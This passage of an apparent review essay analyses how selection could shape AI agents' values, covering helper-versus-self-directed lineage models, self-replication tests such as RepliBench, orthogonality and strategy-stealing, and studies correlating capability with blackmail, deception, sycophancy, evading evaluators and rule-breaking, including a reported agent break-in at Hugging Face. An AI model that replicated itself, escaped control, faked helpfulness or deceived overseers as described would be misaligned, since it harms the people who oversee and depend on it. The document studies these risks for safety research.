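This is greatest when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*. If general failures occur in 2% of generations and helping costs 10%, a fifth of the instances in the winning lineage help. A lineage with no helpers grows faster until the first general failure, which eliminates it.

Mistakes by people weaken the insurance because some of the help after a failure goes to instances that never earned it. An AI lineage that can restore itself also needs less help. With *h* for the lineage's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to restore it, the winning share becomes

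*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*h*/*r*

or zero if this is negative. For the same failure rate and cost as before, the formula gives these shares of helpers:

| How accurately people identify helpers | AI can't restore itself | AI restores itself a tenth as well as people can |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, no level of accuracy preserves any help. The AI can reach this point long before it is independent of people in any ordinary sense.

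The result also depends on each instance deciding independently whether to help. Copies of one model often respond to the same situation in the same way. If every instance in a lineage made the same choice, a mixture would give no protection, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping.

### How the incentive disappears

Lo and Zhao then ask whether these conditions would last. A lineage could spend the same resources on its own backup systems instead of helping people. Once backup protects it better for the same resources, selection favors only backup, and the share of helpers falls to zero at once. If the AI population grows while people's capacity to restore it doesn't, each instance also gets less help after a failure, so helping becomes less worthwhile even if backup technology never improves.

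People who reward AI systems face a similar problem. Checking which systems really help takes effort, but the results also benefit people who didn't check. In the model, if careful people gain nothing extra, selection among humans eliminates them. Human evolution is an odd way to represent this, since laws and institutions can change much faster. But a company that pays for careful audits has a similar reason to stop if its competitors can rely on them for free.

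In the model, self-directed AI harms people more as it becomes more common, so the human population can decline even if selection preserves some helpful behaviour.

People could penalise self-directed systems by denying them computing power or refusing to deploy them. In Lo and Zhao's example, an instance loses 10% of its copies by really helping, 15% by pretending to help and 20% by escaping human control, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Really helping preserves the most copies only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's copies. With a smaller penalty, an instance keeps more copies by ignoring people. With a 90% penalty, a pretender keeps 85% of its copies, while an honest helper keeps 82% because evaluators sometimes penalise it by mistake. Release tests could also favour pretenders if developers made them very strict without making them more accurate.

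When the penalties end, the values they supported start to decline. If helping lowers an instance's fitness by 5%, people reward everyone equally and failures are rare, the ratio of fully helpful instances to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation. The decline can be much slower if people still reward helpers to some extent. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the average share of helpful behaviour stayed at 87% or more over the first human generation, although it would eventually fall to between 20% and 48%. Observers could easily conclude from the early figures that the values were stable.

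None of this is based on measurements of real AI systems. Lo and Zhao say that failure rates, accuracy and self-repair are hard to estimate, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model is most useful for showing which factors matter, above all whether rewards reach the systems that earned them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Most biologists and philosophers in this debate agree that uncontrolled copying would be dangerous, but they disagree about how soon it might happen. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that current trends may soon produce AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem"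 scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals gives false reassurance. Breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which had little to do with whether they could control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the human advantage that makes control possible. Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve faster than animals, because a model can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design. Their main recommendation, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, is that humans keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

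Müller and colleagues were responding to Boudry and Friederich, who had argued that companies and customers were domesticating AI. They reply that this argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and change an open-weight model, and many users, hobbyists and competitors select among the results. Müller and colleagues think this process is more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central programme, and their differing preferences led to variety instead of one dominant type.

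This answer is convincing while people choose which models to copy, but it is weaker once agents pay for their own copies. Customers then choose the service they want, not what the agent does with the income. Even if customers' tastes vary widely, the agents that reinvest more will grow faster in each market. Hendrycks expected competition among companies to have a similar effect.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the better versions become parents of later ones. Müller and colleagues see it as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that researchers chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions reproduce. He contrasts the system with Tierra, an older simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone choosing among them.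 Parasites and arms races appeared in Tierra, although the programs never left their closed environment.

Boudry thinks it plausible that somebody will eventually release self-copying AI, by accident or on purpose, and he supports measures to prevent it. He also accepts a warning from Müller and colleagues that imperfect containment would favour the systems best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without either side winning permanently. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt the escaped ones.

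That comparison leaves out that an agent, unlike a typical virus, might earn money to pay for its next version, and this difference matters for selection. The outcome would depend on whether defenders' systems could grow as fast as such agents. Defenders that spent part of their resources on guarding others would have less to reinvest, so they would start at a disadvantage unless somebody paid them for that protection.

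In a shorter commentary sent to the journal, Boudry wrote that the assessment overstated how near the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious or irreversible harm is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. That principle supports cost-effective controls on copying, but it doesn't establish how likely the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators assess whether the whole system around a model can evolve. They argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to apply without measurable thresholds.

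### What agents can do so far

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the skills an agent would need to replicate. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

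The institute adds that models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require an agent to complete many steps in order, undetected. Models did best at the early stages of obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new computers and keeping access. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages and couldn't retry, it would complete all four 13% of the time.

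RepliBench can provide better evidence that a model is unable to replicate on its own than that it is able to. The AI Security Institute reasons that a model that fails any of the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can perform them all may still fail to combine them.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the first test of whether agents can both break into another computer and copy their whole system there, including the model's parameters, its instructions and the software that lets it act. The test did not measure whether agents were inclined to do this.

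*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rated one earlier study as weak evidence that models can replicate themselves and another, which tested component tasks, as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study demonstrated sustained replication without human help against realistic obstacles, such as the need to find resources, avoid detection and obtain more computing power.

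Agents have also acted without permission outside replication tests. In the most serious case, which Lo and Zhao recount, about 700 agents in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI took part in breaking into Hugging Face's production systems. The break-in doesn't show that an agent can pay for itself or keep its copies running for months.

Anthropic's safety policy originally listed self-replication among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint that didn't require them, and the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds for that level of safeguards.

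No test has yet tracked competing types of agent to see whether those that reinvest more, or resist shutdown, leave more copies. Such a test would need agents that can support themselves and are equally capable but differ in these values. Researchers could start with a closed simulation in which agents do paid work, rent limited computing power and choose how to spend the rest of their earnings, with some trained to accept shutdown and others not. This would show whether real models behave like the two types in the reinvestment example, but not how they would fare against banks, cloud providers and police.

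## What follows if capability and values are independent

Agents that reinvest everything outgrow equally capable agents that don't, so values can affect how far an agent spreads without affecting its abilities. Many arguments about AI start from the idea that a system's abilities and aims are independent. The best-known version is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

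### A claim about possible minds

If capability and values are independent, an extremely capable system could care only about counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is right and then want to do it. Bostrom answers with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. His answer doesn't require Hume to be right, because an agent could have desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it could be a superb planner and never acquire those beliefs. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan well.

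Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised mathematical agents that nobody could build in practice and as physically possible machines.

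Both philosophers describe which agents could exist, but this tells us little about which ones will be common. A tall person can ride a racehorse, but most jockeys are short because light riders have an advantage. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent system any particular goal. He thinks one devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

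### Three claims about populations

The thesis is easily confused with three claims about the agents that actually exist:

- **No correlation now:** among existing agents, capability and values are uncorrelated.
- **No correlation later:** they stay uncorrelated as capability grows.
- **No effect on fitness:** agents with different values spread equally fast.

Population-level orthogonality combines the two claims about correlation. It can hold even if values strongly affect fitness. Suppose there are 400 agents, half more capable and half less capable. Half of each group is acquisitive, meaning they take more access and computing power than their jobs require. Acquisitive agents leave 20% more successors than restrained ones.

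| Type of agent | Number at the start | Successors per agent | Number after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, acquisitive | 100 | 2.4 | 240 |
| Capable, restrained | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Less capable, acquisitive | 100 | 1.2 | 120 |
| Less capable, restrained | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |

After one round, 54.5% of both the capable and the less capable agents are acquisitive, so the correlation between capability and acquisitiveness is still zero. After ten rounds it would remain zero, but 86% of all agents would be acquisitive. A researcher who looked only for a correlation with capability would miss this increase.

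Selection can also create a correlation between capability and a value that started out independent of it. Extra computing power is useful only to an agent that knows how to use it. If acquisitiveness therefore helps capable agents as before but does nothing for the others, 71% of the capable agents are acquisitive after five rounds, compared with 50% of the less capable.

Instrumental convergence is another reason to expect such a link. Bostrom argues that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise that survival and resources would serve their goals. If he is right, more capable agents will be more likely to seek resources and resist shutdown, even if their final goals are just as varied. Resource-seeking is a value in the broader sense of what an agent's behaviour pursues, so values in that sense could depend on capability even if final goals do not.

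### If values made no difference

If all three claims were true, a value's share of the population would change only by drift. If a quarter of all lineages held some value today, its expected share would still be a quarter after a hundred generations. With only a handful of lineages, though, chance would probably have made the value universal or eliminated it by then.

The choices of early developers would have lasting effects, because later competition would have no tendency to correct bad values or erode good ones. Whether the first few companies trained their models to be honest or to flatter users, competition would not push models away from that trait.

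Neutral values would also be the easiest to change deliberately, since a developer would lose no customers by removing one. Even weak pressure against a neutral value would eventually make it less common if the pressure were consistent. If every lineage started with the value, 1% of those that still had it lost it each generation, and none regained it, about 60% would have it after fifty generations. The same pressure would have much less effect on a value that gave lineages a 5% advantage.

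Full independence would be hard to maintain, however, because a capability that spreads brings along the values of the lineage where it arose. If breakthroughs happen in random lineages, each value's expected share stays the same, but its actual share can change sharply with every breakthrough.

### Copying the strategies of others

Agents with different goals might spread equally fast because they can all use the same methods. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examined this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player can't have a guaranteed win in a game like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning plan, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that plan.

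Christiano starts with an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose AI systems with goals that people don't share control 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. If humans split into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems. Humans would keep 99% of the total on average.

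The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that gains about as much influence. That influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it. The humans need only an AI of their own that is as good at finding plans as the unaligned one, so they don't have to watch the unaligned AI and imitate it.

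Groups with different values can plausibly copy each other's ways of making money. If an unaligned AI finds a profitable business, a group with its own AI could find one too and keep the profits. Other strategies work better for larger groups. A group that cooperates only with those who share its values does better when there are many of them, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse.

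In the selection formula, the assumption sets *b*, the direct effect on fitness, to zero for final goals. Christiano considers this a plausible default but lists eleven ways it could fail. Several of these imply conditions that must hold for the assumption to be true.

| What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People can make AI pursue their goals as well as other AI pursues its own | If every very capable AI wants paperclips, only someone who wants paperclips gains by building one |
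| Groups keep their values over time | Later generations, or the institutions people build, come to want something else |
| No group has more to protect | An AI that serves people must keep them alive, while its rival can threaten them with a plague |
| No values are easier to spread by persuasion | A simple ideology wins converts faster than a subtle one |
| No group gains from threats or risks that others refuse | One per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it |
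| All groups care equally about the distant future | Those who care less about it invest less |

Christiano worries most about the first condition, aligning AI with what people want. He worries much less about change between human generations, because our own values came from such change and later generations may be wiser than we are.

Risk-taking is one strategy that others can't simply copy. Suppose a new technology lets its users grow 10% faster but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A group that doesn't care whether the world survives will use it, while a group that does care may refuse. In the 99% of cases where everyone survives, the reckless group will have outgrown any group that refused.

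Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, raised several objections in the discussion that followed, mainly that an AI can't easily be both obedient and competitive. Someone playing chess against a far stronger machine may see that it is taking better positions, but can't match it without handing every move to another machine that plays only to win. An AI that accepts correction and sticks to its user's near-term wishes might likewise lose to one that plans freely over decades.

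Christiano replied that these wishes can be broad. A user could ask an AI to gain influence that will be useful later and to keep the user in control of that influence. If both understand that a rival is gathering more useful resources, the AI serves the user best by doing the same. This answers the objection only if the AI correctly judges what its user would want, and Dai doubted that Christiano had defined that idea well enough. Dai also suggested that an unaligned AI might deliberately choose a strategy that others would find too cruel to copy, such as one that creates suffering minds. Christiano was unsure whether that was possible.

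Surprise attacks are another problem, because a group with 1% of the resources might stay hidden and then destroy everyone else in a single strike. The majority could attack first only if it knew the group existed. If attackers have that much of an advantage, a group's starting share of resources is a poor guide to its final share.

### Growing first and spending later

An agent whose aims use up resources can't put everything into growth while it pursues them. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future of civilisation, argued that it can grow first and pursue them later. He imagined two civilisations that begin to settle the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can expand at nearly full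 speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available and only then use their resources for happy lives.

Until then, the only extra thing the Eudaimonians carry is the instruction to do this. Self-copying probes would need engines, fuel, factories and enormous stores of data. Shulman estimates that the instruction might add a billionth to the data and slow the probes by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a smaller difference than chance events such as meteorite strikes would cause.

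Even this tiny handicap would matter if the race went on forever. But the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach, so the Locusts don't have time to build up a lead. Shulman also expects computers to preserve the instruction far better than organisms preserve their genes, because computers can compare copies and correct errors.

The same approach would help the agents that earned 5% a month and spent a tenth of those earnings on other aims. In two years, they would spend about 21% of their starting resources on those aims. An agent that reinvested everything for two years could then spend 35% of its starting resources on them and still have as much left as the others.

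### What deferral requires

Some aims, such as helping people who are ill today, can't wait. When waiting is possible, an agent that earns 5% a month will prefer to wait only if it values help next month more than about 95% as much as the same help today. Less patient agents will spend earlier and grow more slowly.

Commercial competition also differs from Shulman's race in that it usually has no end. An agent that waits for its rivals to stop growing may wait forever. In that case it would keep up with them, but its good intentions would never affect anyone else. If it starts spending on its values while they are still growing, it begins to fall behind then, though from a stronger position.

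The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about races to colonise space, replied to Shulman that the plan could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to build self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

Uncertainty is a further reason to spend early. If an agent has a 6% chance each month of losing everything, for instance through shutdown or theft, a 5% return doesn't make up for the risk. The agent could also lose its intention. Error correction prevents copying mistakes, but it doesn't stop a developer from deliberately retraining the model. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He adds that an agent may drop part of its goals if storing them takes more resources than they are likely to be worth, so a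 plan is safest when it needs little storage, as Shulman's instruction does.

Waiting also doesn't protect what the agent cares about in the meantime. An agent that values living people has to keep them alive throughout the race, and a rival can demand concessions by threatening them, whereas the Locusts have nothing comparable to lose. Christiano mentions the extreme option of storing some people and reviving them later, which he thinks would be workable, though most people would hate it.

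A civilisation may not be safe even after the race ends. If attack is easier than defence, one that turned to creating happy lives would have to keep building weapons or lose what it had. Shulman thinks the distances between stars would help the defenders. The Locusts might also burn whole galaxies for a slight gain in speed. Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians would do the same early on, if it left more resources for happy lives in the end. If every side wanted resources for later use, all could gain by agreeing to burn less. But Locusts who don't care what is left at the end have no reason to agree.

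Competition puts less pressure on values that take few resources to act on. Christiano has argued elsewhere that it puts almost no pressure on an AI that would use a millionth of its resources to satisfy the wishes of weaker beings. This fits the rule of thumb for drift. In a population of 10,000, N × s for such a value is 0.01, so chance matters far more than selection. However, a millionth may not be enough to keep people alive. If a race between AI systems heated the oceans, for example, people would need huge shelters to survive.

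### Selection on values or on patience

Some participants in online debates about AI safety expect selection to favour both agents whose values are useful in themselves, such as a liking for resources, and agents that want something else but are patient and rational enough to gather resources first. An agent can do well with suitable values, with patience, or with some of each, but agents short of both will lose out.

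In the reinvestment example, let *v* be the share of its income that an agent would like to spend on other aims, and *p* the share of that spending it puts off. The agent spends *v* × (1 − *p*) of its income now and reinvests the rest. An agent with *v* = 10% and *p* = 90% spends 1% of its income now, so it grows as fast as an agent with *v* = 1% and *p* = 0.

As *p* approaches 1, *v* stops mattering, so patience removes selection on values. Agents that spent a tenth of their income fell from half of the population to 24% over twenty years of competition with agents that reinvested everything. If they had put off nine-tenths of that spending, they would have fallen only to 47%.

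People who hold this view expect early AI agents to be short-sighted and inconsistent in roughly the ways humans are. Selection among these agents would act mainly on their values, and values that put an agent at a disadvantage, such as concern for people, would become rarer. Later agents would plan over long periods, and selection would act mainly on how well they planned. The mix of final goals would then change much more slowly, and agents with very different goals would behave alike while they were all still gathering resources.

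How much concern for people survived would therefore depend on how many generations passed before agents became patient. A value that lowers its bearers' fitness by 5% per generation falls from half of the population to 44% after five generations and to 7% after fifty. The early period could also end sooner if agents learned to make binding agreements, because they could then agree not to sacrifice what they valued in order to compete.

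Patience could be a disadvantage at first. An agent focused on the long run may lose to a cruder rival that is better at surviving the next round, just as a company that invests everything in its future fails if it can't pay this month's wages. A sufficiently capable agent would foresee this and keep enough in reserve. Less capable agents might not, and if selection kept removing them, it would act on values for longer.

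## Whether capability and values go together in existing models

How fast a value hitchhikes depends on how strongly it correlates with capability, which researchers can estimate from existing models. They score each model on capability and on a disposition such as flattery, then compare the two rankings.

The usual measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n models it equals

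1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models in order of capability rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th for flattery, the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Small samples produce large correlations by chance. For the fifteen models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), unrelated rankings would give anything between −0.52 and 0.52 in 95% of cases.

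### Knowing what is right and doing it

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad attempt to compare safety tests with capability. It covered 26 chat models and 27 base models, which had not yet had chat training. It combined 12 exams into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of exams on which the models differ most. That mix captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' exam scores.

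About half of the safety tests tracked capability closely. Scores on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, correlated with capability at 0.82, and scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, at 0.81. The capability exams correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average. These two safety tests therefore mostly measure knowledge, and a model that can identify a wrong action may still take that action.

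Tests of how models behave gave different results. More capable models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, and they did worse on text adventure games used to measure harm and power-seeking, although the game scores varied little. They were also slightly worse at resisting attempts to get round their refusals. Scores on three tests of social bias correlated only weakly with capability, some positively and some negatively.

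### Preferences that become more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. From choices among 500 outcomes, they estimated each outcome's utility, a number representing how much the model prefers it. The choices of more capable models fitted these utilities better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

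More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this comes from training on overlapping text. If they are right, competition among the leading models would change values little, because selection can only act on differences. But the shared values would still spread as these models replaced weaker ones. Part of the convergence may be an artefact, since a weak model that answers almost at random will resemble no other model.

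More capable models were more averse to gaining power by force and more opposed to having their own values changed later. Models at every capability level moderately liked gaining power without force. On 150 American policy proposals, most models clustered on the left, so there was little variation in political stance to correlate with capability.

Critics question whether these choices amount to values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports cycles in models' choices that no single ranking can explain. Assuming that a model switches between several rankings often predicts its new choices better than a single ranking does. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what a person would pay for various items, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This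 is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues, because the models were judging someone else's preferences.

The results may also depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed much the same across seven languages and several phrasings of the question, but they checked this only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Swapping the order of the two options changed some answers. When the choice was close, GPT-4o tended to pick option A whatever it contained, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick option B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average over both orders, which makes the utilities fit better.

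A preference that stays the same when the question is reworded may still have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models rewards for good essays, translations and other writing, using outcomes the models had said they preferred. They conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that the preferences motivate a model elsewhere. Finding out a model's values, in the sense of the goals it acts on, therefore requires testing its behaviour.

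### Blackmail, deception, flattery and refusal

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) put models in invented scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The study also tested whether models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* includes a task in which some models declined to argue for a false claim. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models showed the behaviour more.

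| Behaviour | Number of models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's preferred answer (Ren and colleagues) | 26 | +0.67 |
| Blackmailing or leaking (Wang and colleagues) | 21 | +0.44 |
| The same, with more models added | 40 | +0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (Wang and colleagues) | 21 | +0.08 |
| The same, with more models added | 41 | +0.34 |
| Declining to argue for a false claim (*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*) | 15 | +0.76 |

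If each standard deviation of capability adds 0.5 to relative fitness, as in the earlier example, hitchhiking raises the tendency to blackmail by 0.22 standard deviations per generation at a correlation of +0.44, and by 0.08 at +0.16. The drop between the two samples could be due to chance. Among the 19 added models alone, the correlation was close to zero.

The relationship between capability and deception depends on the kind of task. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral version and a version with a reason to deceive, such as a reward or a threat of replacement. An agent deceived if, for example, it claimed to have downloaded a file after its tool had reported that the file didn't exist. Given a reason to deceive, more capable models generally deceived less when using tools and slightly more when coding. In long tasks nearly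 every model deceived most of the time, so capability could explain little of the difference between models.

The evidence on flattery is thinner for newer models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false pressure in 18% of cases, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1. Two models can't establish a trend, but this comparison gives no sign that greater capability protects against flattery. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared languages within each model and found that models gave in more in the languages where they were more accurate, but a fuller statistical analysis found little consistent association.

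Some tests can't show whether values correlate with capability because many models get the same score. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar test of blackmail, leaking and lethal choices, in which Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and the small GPT-5.4-nano never took the harmful action. Yet Sonnet 5 deceived in 68% of Xu and colleagues' coding tasks when it had a reason to. So scores of zero on one test don't show that the models are safe in general, or that capable and less capable models have the same values.

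A model can also look cautious because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared on it, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had the safest score and was one of the weakest on science questions.

### Why twelve models may count as three

All of these correlations treat each model as independent evidence, but models from one maker share training data, methods and rules. Biologists have the same problem, since two related species may share a trait only because their common ancestor had it. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), which applies the point to languages, credits Joseph Felsenstein with showing in 1985 how to get independent comparisons from related cases.

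Suppose three makers each have four models, and each maker has its own policy on refusals.

| Maker | Capability scores | Share of risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20%, 24%, 24%, 20% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 40%, 44%, 44%, 40% |
| C | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60%, 64%, 64%, 60% |

Among models from the same maker, capability and refusal are unrelated. Across all twelve models, the ordinary correlation is 0.90, but only because the maker with the most capable models happens to be the strictest. If makers A and C swapped policies, the correlation would be −0.90.

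With twelve independent models, a correlation of 0.90 would almost never occur by chance. But three makers fall into perfect order, rising or falling, one time in three. A standard correction estimates how many independent models would be as informative:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × C × V)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number of models per maker, C is the share of the variation in capability that lies between makers, and V is the same share for the value. In the example, C is about 0.83 and V is about 0.99, so the twelve models provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

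The samples behind the published correlations have the same weakness. Of the 33 chat models that Mazeika and colleagues list, 23 are versions of Llama or Qwen. Wang and colleagues at first found a trade-off between AgentHarm and a test of recognising unsafe behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, and leaving out one developer's models could move it to −0.22 or +0.39.

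A correlation that comes from makers' policies can still cause hitchhiking. If customers adopt C's models because they are the most capable, refusals become more common, regardless of why C is strict. Because this is linkage rather than pleiotropy, it lasts only as long as C's models are the most capable.

### Comparing relatives

Felsenstein's solution was to use the differences between close relatives. Two sister species started from the same ancestor, so any difference between them arose after they split. The equivalent for AI models is to compare versions or sizes from one maker, or a derivative with its parent.

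Wang and colleagues calculated separate correlations for six developers with at least four models each. The correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged only +0.14 for blackmail and leaking and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Among models of similar capability, both measures still differed considerably between developers.

Rule-breaking does not consistently rise or fall between successive versions of a model either. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents targets they could meet only by breaking a rule. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial could reach its quota by changing their laboratory results. The newer model broke rules less often in five of nine product families and more often in four. Only two of these changes clearly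 exceeded chance, and both were increases. OpenAI's rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and Grok's from 40.0% to 62.8%.

Comparing larger and smaller models in the same family also gives mixed results. OpenAI's larger open-weight model broke rules in 36.2% of runs and its smaller one in 28.8%, but Alibaba's larger Qwen3.6 model broke them in 28.8% and its smaller one in 43.8%. In Xu and colleagues' coding tasks, DeepSeek's larger V4 model deceived half as often as the smaller one when it had a reason to, while Claude Opus 5 deceived more than twice as often as the older and smaller Haiku 4.5. The differences between makers are much larger. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 never broke a rule, while Grok 4.20 did so in most runs.

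*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their parents. Changes in flattery and deception barely correlated with changes in capability (−0.07 and −0.16). Harmful training data shifted behaviour by 0.261 on average, while control data that reduced capability by about as much shifted it by −0.023. What a model learns in fine-tuning therefore affects its behaviour far more than how much capability it loses, although this comparison doesn't show what happens when capability rises.

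A single family can mislead as well. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.99 between reasoning and TruthfulQA scores across eight sizes of Pythia, a family of research models, but a correlation above +0.78 across larger models from several families. Giving each family its own average isn't enough either, because some members of a family are more closely related than others. *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that, when applied to languages, this method treats Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. Models also learn from other families' outputs, so their history isn't a simple tree.

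### When a trend reflects a choice

Developers train values on purpose, and their policies change over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, so anything that most developers began doing in 2025 or 2026 will look like an effect of capability. The strong correlation between capability and declining to argue for false claims may have arisen this way, or because companies that can afford very capable models also spend more on safety training. If so, it could disappear when companies change their policies, even if capability develops as before.

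Developers' choices can also explain a missing trend, because they may train away flattery that would otherwise increase with capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several groups have reported more misbehaviour in more capable agents, but it didn't verify their results.

The best way to tell whether values come with capability or from developers' choices is to test models before developers train their values. Ren and colleagues came close to this by testing base models. Among these, the correlation between capability and repeating the user's preferred answer was 0.66, almost the same as among the chat models, so chat training can't be its main cause. OpenAI ran a similar test on a single model when it compared o3 at different points in its capability training, before any safety training. Outside researchers can run such tests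 only on open-weight families whose makers publish the base models.
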